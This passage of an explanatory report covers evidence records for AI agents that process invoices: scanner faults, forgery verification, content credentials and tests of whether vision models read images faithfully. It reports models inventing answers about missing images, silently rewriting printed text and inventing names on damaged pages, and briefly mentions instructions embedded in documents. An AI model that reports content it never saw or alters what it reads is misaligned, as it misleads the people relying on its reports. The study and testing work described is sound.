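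The position on the page needs a separate entry. A scroll request gives a direction and a number of wheel clicks, but how far the page moves depends on the application, so the program should read the resulting position from the browser. It should save the window size with the position, because many sites rearrange or hide columns in a narrow window.

The page length, window height and scroll positions matter most when an agent claims that something is absent. Suppose a list of payments is 3,200 pixels long and the window shows 900 at a time. Screenshots from positions 0, 800, 1,600 and 2,300 cover all of it. If the second screenshot starts at 1,000 instead, the strip from 900 to 1,000 is missing, and it is tall enough to contain a payment. A reviewer could not detect the gap from the images alone, since each one looks complete.

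The record also needs the full names and versions of the model, the agent software, the browser and the program that resized the image. The model version even affects the image itself, because image size limits differ between models.

SWGDE's forensic advice is to record the complete web address, including session information where available. In a bank portal, however, that information might let a thief take over a session that is still open. The program can remove it before saving the address, provided it logs the removal, because the saved address will differ from the original.

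### The scanner that changed the digits

All these steps protect a file that already exists. ISO/IEC's standard explicitly excludes the conversion of analogue data to digital form, so it doesn't cover scanning paper. The Xerox copiers introduced false digits during scanning, before anyone could hash the file.

Kriesel's account also shows how little the people responsible knew about the fault. He found the false room sizes on 24 July 2013 and told Xerox the next day. For a week, nobody in its support departments could explain the errors, although helpdesk staff reproduced them on their own machines. He published his findings on 1 August. Five days later, a reader found a notice about character substitution in a copier's settings menu, and a Xerox vice president confirmed that the company knew it could happen with "normal" compression. Two notices in a roughly 300-page manual also mentioned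 it.

Xerox recommended the factory setting, "higher", and said on 7 August that customers who used the factory settings would not see the problem. Two days later, Kriesel produced false digits with that setting at 300 dpi, well above Xerox's stated minimum of 200 dpi. On 12 August, Xerox confirmed a software bug that could affect every compression mode. Ten days later, it began releasing patches for hundreds of thousands of machines, but it had no central list of customers, so nobody knew how many machines remained unpatched.

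Most of the safeguards described so far would have missed this. A capture record of "compression higher, 300 dpi" would have matched the manufacturer's advice, though it could later have helped identify suspect files. Scanning each page twice would not have caught the errors on the model that repeated them. Rule 4 would also have failed, because a clerk reading the scan would have seen the same crisp 8 as the agent, and the two amounts would have matched.

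Kriesel's own test would have caught it. He printed a page of numbers in 7-point type, scanned it, ran OCR on the scan and compared the result with the numbers he had printed. Many sixes had become eights. He checked the differences by eye, since OCR also makes mistakes. As a capture rule, this could read:

Before a scanner supplies files to the archive, and after every change to its software or settings, staff scan a test page of known digits printed in the smallest type found on the company's invoices. A program compares the scan with the known digits, and a person checks every difference. If the scanner changed any digit, its files stay out of the archive.

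The page should contain many digits. If a scanner changes a share p of the sixes, independently of one another, a page with n sixes reveals the fault with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the software gets one six in 500 wrong and the errors are independent, a page with 2,000 sixes has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.998²⁰⁰⁰) of containing at least one error. The real chance may well be lower, because the Xerox software chose its replacements from shapes on the same page, so errors depended on what else was printed there. Kriesel points out that wherever the software reused a patch, the file can't be used to prove which characters were on the original sheet. For large payments, the clerk should therefore read the amount from the paper, and the mailroom should keep the paper until the payment has cleared.

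### Storage for 200 screenshots

The following estimate is for a task with 200 screenshots, assuming a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a standard-tier model, and lossless PNG files. The file sizes are rough assumptions for ordinary office screens, and photographs or detailed maps would need several times as much storage. The resized image gets the same file size allowance as the original because shrinking blurs the edges of letters, which makes the image harder to compress.

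| Saved at each step | Assumed size | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original screenshot, 1,920 × 1,080 | 0.6 MB | 120 MB |
| Image sent to the model, 1,456 × 819 | 0.6 MB | 120 MB |
| Page code and accessibility tree, compressed | 0.1 MB | 20 MB |
| Total | 1.3 MB | 260 MB |

The two sets of images would take up at most about 2 GB, their uncompressed size. The hashes add less than 20 kB, since three files per step make 600 SHA-256 values of 32 bytes each.

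A company that runs 50 such tasks on each of 250 working days would collect about 3.3 TB a year. OHCHR repeats IT specialists' advice to keep at least three copies, on two types of storage, with one kept in another place. Three copies would take up just under 10 TB, which a few ordinary hard drives can hold.

The company could save nearly half of this by keeping only the hash of each resized image and recreating the image when someone needs it. The hash would show whether the recreated image was identical, but a later version of the resizing software might produce slightly different pixels, and the exact original would then be lost. SWGDE prefers video to still images. Recording a half-hour task at one megabit per second would add about 225 MB. Video shows what happened between screenshots, but compression at that rate can blur small print, so it can't replace the stills.

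Privacy is likely to be a bigger constraint than disk space. SWGDE advises preserving as much data as possible, while OHCHR warns against over-collection and asks investigators to assess relevance before they save anything. An agent's software can rarely assess relevance in advance, because a screen it reads at step 40 may turn out to support a claim at step 200. It has to save everything while the task runs, including other customers' names and balances, and the company has to delete irrelevant captures later under its retention rules.

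## Judging whether the document itself can be trusted

A forged invoice can be scanned and read as accurately as a genuine one. Suppose page 1 of the invoice has a line that the supplier's earlier invoices did not, "Our bank details have changed", followed by a new account number. If a fraudster wrote that line, the company will pay €18,460.00 into the wrong account, even if the mailroom hashes the scan on arrival and the agent reads every digit correctly.

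The agent could claim that the invoice lists this account, or that the account belongs to the supplier. The scan proves the first claim, but no image of the page can settle the second, because an honest change of bank and a fraudulent one can produce exactly the same page. For the second claim, the page therefore does not meet Zhu and Chang's condition for sufficient evidence. Someone has to look outside the document, and journalists and archivists have each developed methods for doing that.

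### How journalists verify an image

*Verifying Online Information* (Urbani, 2020), a guide from the training organisation First Draft, divides verification into five checks: provenance (is this the original item?), source (who made it?), date, location and motivation. The simpler question of whether the event happened at all comes first. For example, anyone who receives a video of chaos at Chicago's O'Hare airport should start by looking for reports of problems there.

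Provenance comes first because a mistake there makes the other checks unreliable. Someone who studies a copy may date the repost and identify the reposter. In *Verifying Videos and Images*, a handout from the investigative group Bellingcat, Toler therefore advises looking for the first source rather than the most popular one. A reverse image search, which finds matching pictures online, can show that a supposedly new photograph is years old.

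The person who uploaded a picture may not have taken it. In *Verifying Images*, a chapter of the *Verification Handbook* for journalists, Barot suggests questioning the uploader directly and requesting other pictures from the same moment, since people rarely take only one at a newsworthy event. The journalist then compares the answers with the weather, signs and number plates in the picture. A platform's timestamp shows when the picture was uploaded. The camera's metadata may show when it was taken, but the camera's clock can be wrong, and most social networks remove the metadata.

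Urbani grades each check on a five-step scale. For the check on who took a photograph, an anonymous email gets the lowest grade. The highest grade requires that the source answered questions and that the answers fit the metadata, the weather reports and the source's online history. An agent's record could use a similar scale in its origin field, because "verified: yes" wouldn't show how much anyone had checked.

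A genuine picture can also mislead. During Hurricane Sandy, people shared a photograph of soldiers guarding the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier, supposedly in the storm. Barot notes that the photograph was real but had been taken a month earlier. Mehandru and Koenig, in *ICTs, Social Media, & the Future of Human Rights*, call this misattribution and distinguish it from staging and technical manipulation. Examining pixels can reveal only manipulation. Resubmitting last year's genuine invoice is an office example of misattribution. Mehandru and Koenig's gold standard is agreement between physical evidence, documents and testimony.

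### Two fakes and how journalists exposed them

Screenshots of posts and articles are especially easy to fake. In a guide for the Global Investigative Journalism Network, BBC journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh lists three methods: using a photo editor, using a website that generates fake posts, and changing the page code of a real post.

One such screenshot showed an article by the Canadian outlet Global News that described gardening as a sign of far-right extremism. Full Fact's *Article saying gardening is a sign of ‘far-right extremism’ does not exist* sets out the checks that exposed it:

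1. A Google search for the article found nothing.
2. The outlet's website did not contain it.
3. The outlet's Twitter account had not shared it.
4. A spokesperson told Reuters that Global News had never published it.
5. The reporter named as its author called the screenshot fake.

The first three results are weaker because an outlet can delete an article, which is why Sardarizadeh recommends web archives. The last two are stronger because the spokesperson and the reporter were in a position to know. None of the five steps required inspecting the image, and its appearance would not have helped much. In another case, Full Fact's *The Atlantic did not publish headline calling Trump ‘Literally Hitler’* found that the fake closely resembled a real article by the same author with the same date, so a correct layout may only mean that the forger had a genuine example to copy.

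Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes a more elaborate fake that technology journalist Casey Newton dealt with in January 2026. An anonymous Reddit post alleged that a delivery app gave its drivers a "desperation score". Newton contacted the poster, who sent a photograph of an Uber Eats staff badge and, the next day, an 18-page technical document marked "Confidential".

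The document fooled Newton at first. Newton then asked the poster for a colleague who could explain it, but the poster had none to offer. Google's Gemini found a hidden watermark in the badge, which showed that Google's AI had generated or edited it. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the poster broke off contact. A former ride-sharing engineer later pointed out that companies don't write such documents. Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026) reported DoorDash's denial, but this is weaker evidence because a guilty company would probably have denied it too.

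Newton observes that an 18-page technical document used to be credible partly because few people would take the time to write one as a prank. Because of AI, the apparent effort is no longer evidence that a document is real. The badge and the document came from the same person, so they could not corroborate each other, however well they matched.

### How archivists examine a record

Archivists use diplomatics, the study of individual records and how they came about. It began in seventeenth-century France as a way to test the documents behind claims to inherited rights. Duranti and MacNeil, in *The Protection of the Integrity of Electronic Records*, explain that it identifies a record by its formal parts and not by the information it conveys. Those parts include its form, the people involved, the action it belongs to, and the archival bond, which is its link to other records of the same activity.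 Applied to the invoice, the method raises these questions:

| Element | Meaning | In the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Whoever has the authority to issue the record | The supplier |
| Writer | Whoever has the authority to compose its content | The supplier's billing clerk |
| Addressee | Whoever it is meant for | The company |
| Originator | The owner of the electronic address it came from | The owner of the sending account, if it came by email |
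| Creator | Whoever's files it belongs in | The company, which received and filed it |
| Archival bond | Links to related records | The order, the delivery note, earlier invoices |

A fraudster with one old invoice can copy the form and the author's name. The archival bond, which links a document to related records, is harder to fake because those records are in other people's files. Changing a bank account is also a separate action from asking for payment, so it should have its own record, such as a letter from someone at the supplier with authority over its accounts. A single line on an invoice does not provide that record.

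A digital signature would help identify the sender, but it would not show that the person who signed was allowed to change the account. Duranti, in *Digital Diplomatics*, compares it to a medieval seal, since both attest to a record's origin and show that it is intact. But the seal also expressed its owner's authority, while the signature is only a mathematical expression.

Archivists and journalists start from opposite assumptions. Duranti and MacNeil hold that when a company moves its records to a new system and keeps relying on them in its business, this reliance in itself authenticates the new versions. The *Verification Handbook*, as quoted in the University of Minnesota's *Evaluating Visual Information*, tells journalists to assume that content from the public is inaccurate or out of context until they have checked it. Both assumptions make sense, because an archivist usually receives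 records from a known organisation with fixed procedures, while a journalist may get a picture from a stranger.

An agent that finds the invoice in the company's accounting system might apply the archivists' assumption when it should apply the journalists'. Duranti's definition of a record includes documents an organisation received and set aside for action, so a forged invoice becomes one of the company's records when the accounts department files it. The filing is good evidence of when the invoice arrived, but not of who sent it. A workable rule is to trust records the company made itself, such as its purchase orders, and to treat everything from outside as unverified. Even the company's own supplier file needs care, because someone may have updated it from an earlier forged letter.

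### Signed origin data

Some files carry evidence of their origin. C2PA's Content Credentials are digitally signed packets of information inside files. In an example from C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, a camera records details about itself, a thumbnail of the photograph, and hashes that bind the packet to the photograph. Editing software can later add a record of its changes. The format also covers PDFs and common office files.

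To validate a file, a program finds the most recent packet and checks its signature, its timestamp and whether the signing certificate is still good. It then checks the recorded statements and any earlier files that went into this one, and compares the hashes with the content. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists three results, which are "valid", "trusted" and no credentials. "Valid" means the packet and the content are intact, but the signer may be unknown to C2PA. "Trusted" means the signer is also on C2PA's list.

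A forger with their own certificate could therefore get a "valid" result. Even a "trusted" result mainly identifies the signer, which is often the software's maker. A trusted signature from a PDF program would show which tool exported the invoice, but not whether the supplier sent it. SoftwareSeni's *How C2PA Content Credentials Work and What Their Limits Are* gives the example of a camera that correctly signs a photograph of a screen showing a fake.

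A screenshot loses the credentials because it is a new file containing only the pixels. C2PA warns against taking screenshots for this reason. A hidden watermark can survive a screenshot. So can a fingerprint, which is a value computed from the picture's content that a service can look up later. However, C2PA acknowledges that attackers can sometimes remove or fake watermarks and that fingerprint matches are only probable.

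An agent that works from screenshots loses this evidence at every step. Models such as Claude receive no image metadata, so an ordinary program has to validate the original file when it arrives and give the model the result as text.

At present, a check for content credentials would rarely find any. C2PA (2026) announced in February that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of the standard, and 54 products from 31 companies had passed its conformance tests by May. But IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a count by the news industry's technical standards body, found credentials in only 15 of 6,845 images from websites by July 2026, or 0.22%. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own site. Phone makers have contributed to the gap. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) criticised Samsung for adding credentials only to AI-edited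 pictures on its Galaxy S25 phones.

C2PA advises caution with any file whose credentials are missing or invalid. Adoption is so low that this would include almost every file an agent sees, and an invoice that arrives on paper cannot have credentials at all. Missing credentials are therefore almost no evidence about whether an invoice can be trusted.

### How well people and software detect AI forgeries

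AI-made receipts have become common among the fakes companies catch. AppZen, which sells software for checking expenses, found none among the fraudulent documents it flagged in March 2025. The share rose to about 14% that September, according to ICAEW's *Expenses fraud how to spot an AI generated receipt* (2025), and to 70.8% by mid-May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud*. The 1,471 AI-made receipts totaled $148,143, or about $100 each. These percentages are shares of the fakes AppZen caught, so better detection could explain part of the rise. AppZen's co-founder says in Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* that fakes remain an extremely small percentage of all receipts.

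People are poor at spotting fake documents by eye. ChannelNews reported in *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* that participants in a test of more than 3,000 documents altered with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 identified the fakes 50.1% of the time. *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that people noticed visual flaws better than AI models did but were worse at deciding which receipts were fake. The fakes often contained arithmetic errors, which people can't see at a glance. Newer image models may make fewer of these errors.

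People with lending experience also struggle to spot forged documents. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents edit 47 genuine bank statements, payslips and tax forms, replacing the owners' identities with those of three invented loan applicants and leaving the amounts, dates and layouts unchanged. Three people who had worked in lending each reviewed one applicant's file without knowing about the edits. Of their 132 judgements, 14 (10.6%) named a real sign of forgery.

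All 14 mismatches the reviewers caught involved account or taxpayer numbers. The reviewers also complained about cropped-looking transactions and uneven backgrounds, but the genuine statements had the same features. They caught 9 of 23 mismatches within a single document, but only 5 of 78 that required comparing documents, and nobody reported that account numbers differed between payslips and bank statements. In the 31 documents without a mismatch, they found nothing. The study had only three reviewers, paid $25 or $30 each, and no genuine documents for comparison, so the percentages may not apply to lenders generally. The pattern still matters for agents, because software can compare account numbers across 47 documents without fatigue.

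Automated detectors do better than chance, but their results vary widely. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) had image generators remake 545 photographs of documents and as many ordinary photographs, then set six detectors to accept 95% of the genuine pictures. The best detector caught 73% of the AI-made ordinary pictures and 59% of the AI-made documents. Traces of AI generation in documents tend to cluster in small areas, especially dense text, but many detectors examine a section from the middle of the image, which on a document can be mostly blank paper.

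Small edits are even harder to detect. *AIForge-Doc* (2026) tested detectors on receipts and forms in which AI had repainted selected fields. It measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random forgery as more suspicious than a random genuine document, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Eftsure's *Is there still a way to tell a real document* reports that a general detector scored 0.751 and a specialised document detector scored 0.563, down from 0.98 on the kind of forgeries it was built for. GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 0.509.

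Newer detectors can be much better. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports 95.77% accuracy on a test set built around GPT-Image-2 pictures. But even at that accuracy, most alarms would be false in an accounts department where forgeries are rare. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 is forged and the detector is right 95.77% of the time on both forged and genuine ones. Among 100,000 invoices, it would catch about 96 of the 100 forgeries but also flag about 4,226 genuine invoices, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. The detector would be useful for choosing which invoices to check first, but an alarm would be a poor basis for rejecting one.

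Asking the model to explain its verdict is also risky. *DocShield* (2026) describes how multimodal models invent plausible reasons when the traces of forgery are faint, so an explanation such as "the font in the account number is slightly irregular" may be a guess.

Researchers disagree somewhat about forged identity documents. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, tested publicly available image models and concluded that they copy the documents' look but not the features that forensic examiners check, so people may overestimate the danger. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026) points out that those forensic tests are weaker on a fully synthetic document, which has no genuine paper or hologram to examine, and recommends checking whether the fields are consistent with each other. The second view is probably the better guide for an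 agent that receives only an uploaded picture.

### What an agent can check and what it can only pass on

The useful checks for an agent compare the document's contents with one another and with outside records, and ordinary code can do much of this. *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes using language models to write such plausibility checks in Python. A reviewer can read and rerun the code, but can't do that with a model's impression that a page "looks genuine".

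| Question | Evidence within the agent's reach | What the agent may report |
|---|---|---|
| Do the amounts add up? | The figures on the invoice | "The amounts add up" |
| Has the company already paid this invoice number? | Its payment records | "The records show no earlier payment" |
| Did the company order the work? | Its purchase orders | "The order number matches an open order" |
| Did the supplier issue the invoice? | Only a letterhead | "The invoice names this supplier" |
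| Did the work take ten hours? | Often none | "The invoice lists ten hours" |
| Does the new account belong to the supplier? | None | "The invoice lists an account that differs from the one on file" |

Every later summary has to keep the wording in the last three rows. If the agent writes "the invoice lists a new account" in its notes and "the supplier has a new account" in its final report, it has added a claim that nobody checked. The agent should likewise report instructions inside a document, such as "Please update your records," as the document's wording, without acting on them.

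For the changed bank details, the agent first compares the new account number with the supplier's file and earlier invoices. If the number is an IBAN, the international account format, a program can also test its check digits. That catches most misreadings, but a fraudster's real account will pass. The agent can go no further by itself, so the company needs a rule for the next step, in the same form as Rule 4:

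Rule 5, version 1, applies to every invoice whose bank account differs from the one in the supplier's file. The agent must not enter the payment or change the file. An employee calls the supplier on a phone number the company had before the invoice arrived and asks someone responsible for the supplier's accounts to read out the account number. The claim that the account belongs to the supplier passes if this number matches the one on the invoice and fails if it doesn't. If the employee cannot reach such a person, the claim stays undecided and the payment waits.

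The employee has to use an older telephone number because a fraudster who forged the account number could also have printed a false contact number on the invoice. The two would agree because they came from the same person, as with Newton's badge and document. The supplier reads the number out so that nobody confirms a number without looking it up. The rule would not stop a dishonest employee in the supplier's accounts department.

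Record A passed under Rule 4 but would not yet pass under Rule 5. According to its origin field, accounts staff "confirmed the invoice with the supplier by telephone", but the field doesn't include which number they called or whether anyone mentioned the bank account.

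## Testing whether a model reads what is in the image

Rules 4 and 5 check one claim at a time. They don't measure how often the company's agent misreads an amount, or show whether the agent's answer came from the scan at all. The company can find out both before it relies on a model by testing it on inputs with known correct answers. The four tests below remove the image, replace it, alter the printed text, and make part of the text illegible.

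### Test 1: remove the image

The simplest test is to ask the model about an invoice without attaching one. The correct answer is that no invoice is attached. If the model reports a total anyway, it has produced a mirage, which is a confident description of an image it never received.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its test set, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to number plates and handwritten notes. The models received each question as text, with no image and no further instructions. GPT-5 then judged whether the answer mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty, and an answer that did neither counted as a mirage. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. The models tested included Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, so GPT-5 judged some of its own answers.

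The questions about text are the most relevant to an invoice agent. With no image to read, Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate, BYR 3342. When asked to transcribe a note, it gave a reminder to check the date on the milk, while a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an apology that began with the initials "T.P." Nothing in the wording of these answers showed that the image was missing.

Ordinary prompt instructions made mirages more common. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. A line stating the number of attachments also raised the rates sharply, even in the consumer apps, where models otherwise noticed missing images more often. An invoice agent's prompt may well contain both instructions, so the company should run the test with its real prompt and change only the image.

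The tester should not tell the model that the image is missing. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 this and asked it to guess, its accuracy was lower in most categories than when it got the same questions without the warning. The warning evidently changes how the model answers, and a model gets no such warning when an upload fails.

The required answer format also affects whether a model answers when the image is missing. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and counted how often the model attempted an answer. With lenient format requirements, the rate rose from 34.1% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 54% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. With strict ones, such as "Only output an integer", it rose from 34.3% to 88.8%. OpenAI explains that the newer model prioritized following the format instruction over declining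 to answer. An invoice agent often works under a similar instruction because a payment form accepts only a number. Its prompt should allow "unreadable" as an answer, and the program should stop when it receives that answer.

Comparable figures for the models of late 2026 are hard to find. The vision sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measure whether the models respond safely to disallowed requests that include images, not whether they read what is in the image. A company that uses a current model has to run the test itself. The jump between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is a good reason to repeat the test after every upgrade.

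A vendor's benchmark score can't replace the test. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the pictures, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. This ratio overstates the problem somewhat because it includes lucky guesses. On the benchmark MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 answered 76.0% of the questions correctly with images and 47.9% without, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. Counting only the accuracy above that level, the model still kept about 45% without the images.

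The researchers also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed. On new questions, it outperformed the leading image models and beat human radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how people write such questions, and those patterns would be useless for a real patient.

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) suggests that mirages have two separate causes. A model may guess from cues in the question, or it may form a false picture internally and answer from that. Removing the cues would stop the guessing but not the false pictures. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, based on the internal activity of two open models. Test designers should consider both causes when choosing questions. A model can guess the answer to "What is the VAT rate on this German invoice?" because 19% is usually right. "What is the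 total?" contains no such cue, so any amount the model gives without an image is invented.

### Test 2: supply a blank or a wrong image

A model can fail to receive the document it needs even when the upload succeeds. The scanner may produce a blank page because the sheet was face down, or the program may attach the invoice from the previous task.

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about a detector that withholds ungrounded answers at run time. It tested 14 models on 19,004 samples with related, unrelated, and blank or noisy images. Without the detector, the models' mirage rates ranged from 57.3% to 75.0%.

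Training can greatly reduce these rates, but not equally for all images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained models to decline when a question came with a blank image, an image from a different field, or an image of the right kind that wasn't the one in question. An AI judge, checked against 420 human labels, compared each answer with a caption of the image the model had actually received. Across 15 training runs on 10 base models, the mirage rate on such inputs fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. Mirages on blank images disappeared, and the remaining ones occurred on wrong images of the right kind.

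Scans of the wrong document are harder to detect than blank pages, which an ordinary program can recognise because nearly all their pixels have the same colour. The wrong invoice still has a total, a date and an account number, so the model can discover the mistake only by comparing the document with the request. If the request is just "What is the total?", there is nothing to compare, and a model that reads the amount from the wrong invoice has done what it was asked. The test therefore needs a request that identifies the document, such as "What is the total on invoice 2026-0417?", together with a scan of invoice 2026-0471.

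A wrong answer in this test also helps locate the fault. If the model reports the total of the invoice it received, it read the image but ignored the invoice number. If it reports an amount that appears nowhere in the image, it invented the amount or took it from another part of its input. A payment agent often has the purchase order too, and could copy the amount from there without reading the scan. The order and invoice amounts usually agree, so nobody would notice. To detect this, the tester can supply an order for €18,000.00 with an invoice for €18,460.00 and ask for the invoice total.

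A model that always declines would pass both of these tests but be useless. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, lowering the mirage rates also made models sometimes decline to answer questions about valid images. The tester therefore also has to include good scans and count how often the model declines to read them.

### Test 3: alter the printed text

A model can use the right image and still replace a word on the page with a more predictable one. A test on clean text can't detect this error, called silent rewriting, because the predictable word and the printed word are the same.

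*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) introduces FaithC4, a benchmark that tests whether a model reads what is in the image. The researchers took 1,455 web texts in English, Chinese and Korean, each short enough to fit on one page, and changed about 5% of the characters. The English texts have three altered versions. One shuffles the inner letters of some words, so "standard" becomes "sdanartd", another substitutes random letters, and the third substitutes letters that look similar. A program then rendered the altered text as a clean page in 9-point type. Every letter is legible and the researchers know what it is, so a model that returns "standard" for "sdanartd" has made an error.

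The test covered eight general vision-language models, five that specialise in OCR, and two traditional OCR programs. The prompt for the general models asked for all the text on the page and did not mention the alterations. On the English pages, the alterations raised the word error rate by at most 0.72 percentage points for the traditional programs, 3.42 for the specialised models, and 6.90 for the general ones. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception among the general models, with an increase of at most 0.23 points.

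The table compares six of the systems on English pages with scrambled words.

| System | Scrambled words misread | Share of these misreadings that restored the original word | Error rate on clean pages | Error rate on unaltered words of scrambled pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (traditional OCR) | 0.69% | 0% | 0.40% | 0.57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.60% | 0% | 0.35% | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37% | 24.0% | 0.73% | 2.45% |
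| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.00% | 27.4% | 0.35% | 2.18% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.95% | 31.3% | 0.40% | 2.93% |
| olmOCR-2 (specialised) | 4.81% | 58.6% | 0.42% | 3.76% |

Lee and colleagues describe the rewriting figures as shares of the altered words, but their categories contain only errors, so the figures appear to be shares of the misread words. If so, olmOCR-2 restored the original spelling of about 2.8% of all scrambled words, rather than more than half.

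The last two columns may matter more in practice, because altering a few words also caused errors in the unaltered words. The error rate on unaltered words rose to as much as 7.3 times the clean-page rate for the general models, and to about nine times for olmOCR-2. Part of the increase may come from the way the scoring program matches words, since even Tesseract's rate rose to 2.7 times its clean-page level on pages with similar-looking letters. The difference between models was not visible on clean pages. Qwen3.5-4B and Gemini 3 Flash made equally few errors there, but on scrambled pages Qwen3.5-4B misread unaltered words about five times as often as Gemini 3 Flash.

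To find the cause, the researchers highlighted a single word on each page and examined Qwen3-VL-4B layer by layer. Several layers gave the scrambled words more weight than the normal spelling, so the model did not simply overlook them. The model rewrote a scrambled word mainly when its internal representation of that word stayed close to that of the original. It rewrote between 7.6% and 10.0% of scrambled words with four to six letters, but none with eight or more. It also never restored a word made of random letters.

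That is mildly reassuring for amounts, because a row of digits has no correct spelling that the model could restore. But FaithC4 left all digits unaltered, so it doesn't measure how models treat them. The closest evidence is a separate test of extracting ten-character product codes from 150 real PDFs. Some systems transcribed the page first and passed the text to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to extract the codes, while others used small models that worked directly from the page image. The median F1 score, which penalises both missed and false codes, was 93.5% for the two-step systems and 68.6% for the small models. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the two-step systems used a much stronger model for the extraction step.

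An invoice total is also more predictable than a product code, because it is the sum of the net amount and the tax. Suppose a supplier mistakenly printed a total of €18,640.00 when the net amount and tax add up to €18,460.00. A model that reports €18,460.00 has corrected the error and hidden it from the company, and the invoice would pass the arithmetic checks that help expose forgeries. For invoices, the tester should therefore change one digit of the total, leave the other amounts alone, and see whether the model reports the printed figure.

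An instruction to copy errors exactly only partly helps. Lee and colleagues tried one on two models, and it reduced the damage from altered text by roughly 30% to 50%. It also raised the word error rate on clean pages, from 0.29% to 0.66% for one model and from 0.25% to 0.34% for the other. Most invoices contain few misprints, so the instruction could easily cause more errors than it prevents. A company should test its prompt with and without the instruction.

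### Test 4: make part of the text illegible

All the altered letters in FaithC4 were easy to see. But on a stained or faded page, some characters are missing, and a model that fills them in has invented text even if its guess is right.

*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a benchmark called KIE-HVQA. It has 400 images of documents such as identity cards, receipts and invoices, with parts of the answers blurred or covered. A model should transcribe the clear characters and any damaged ones that a person could still recognise, and leave a space for the rest. If a stain covers one digit of the invoice total, the right answer is "€18,4_0.00".

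GPT-4o scored 30.21 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35.03, while a much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task scored 58.05. These models are now old, and some of the scores are odd. GPT-4o did worse on clear characters (22.78) than on unclear ones (36.13), which suggests that the scoring also penalised answers in the wrong format. The results table gives identical figures for a small and a large version of another model, probably because of a copying error. The method is more useful than the scores, because any company can run the same test by covering a digit on its own invoices.

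Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, used documents with real damage. Their 175 images come from microfilm of mostly typewritten government papers, largely from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. For privacy reasons, they tested only systems they could run on their own computers. They measured the character error rate (CER), the number of single-character corrections needed to turn the output into the true text, divided by the length of the true text.

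Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode had the lowest median CER, at 1.72%. Its mean CER was 11.17%, slightly worse than that of docTR, a traditional OCR program with a mean of 10.23% and a median of 5.74%. Qwen transcribed most pages very well but failed badly on a few. Some models left out large parts of a page, and others got stuck repeating the same characters.

Other errors were harder to notice. Where possible, the prompt told the models not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" for anything unreadable. Given a patch with no recoverable text, most models still produced plausible words, and different models produced different ones. In lists of names, models added people who were not on the page, even where the print was clear. They also replaced one person or country with another, mostly in legible text. Historians and investigators use this archive to identify victims of state violence,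 so even one false name can do harm.

An average CER hides such errors because it counts wrong characters regardless of their meaning. If a model adds a 20-character name to a page of 2,000 characters, that page's CER rises by one percentage point. The average over 175 such pages rises by less than 0.006 points, and the median may not change. The swapped digits in the invented invoice add even less. They need two corrections, the same as two misread commas, so they raise the CER of a 1,500-character page by 0.13 percentage points.

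Gardella and colleagues suggest scoring names, dates, identifiers and other key facts separately. This can be simple for a payment, because the amount is either right to the cent or wrong.

### A test plan for invoice amounts

The company first has to decide how many errors it can tolerate and how sure it wants to be. Suppose it wants to rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. As with the scanner's test page, a model that misreads 1% of amounts gets n randomly chosen amounts all right with probability 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. A model that reads 299 amounts without an error therefore meets the company's standard. A test of 50 invoices would be too small, since a model with a 1% error rate would get all of them right about 60% of the time.

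A pass mark of zero errors is hard on good models, because one unlucky misreading is enough to fail. Larger samples can allow an error or two and give the same assurance:

| Amounts tested | Errors allowed | Chance of passing with a true error rate of 1% | Chance of passing with a true error rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 97% |

The middle row is a reasonable compromise. Two clerks independently type each amount from the paper and settle any differences before anyone looks at the model's answers. At half a minute per amount, this takes about eight hours of work in total.

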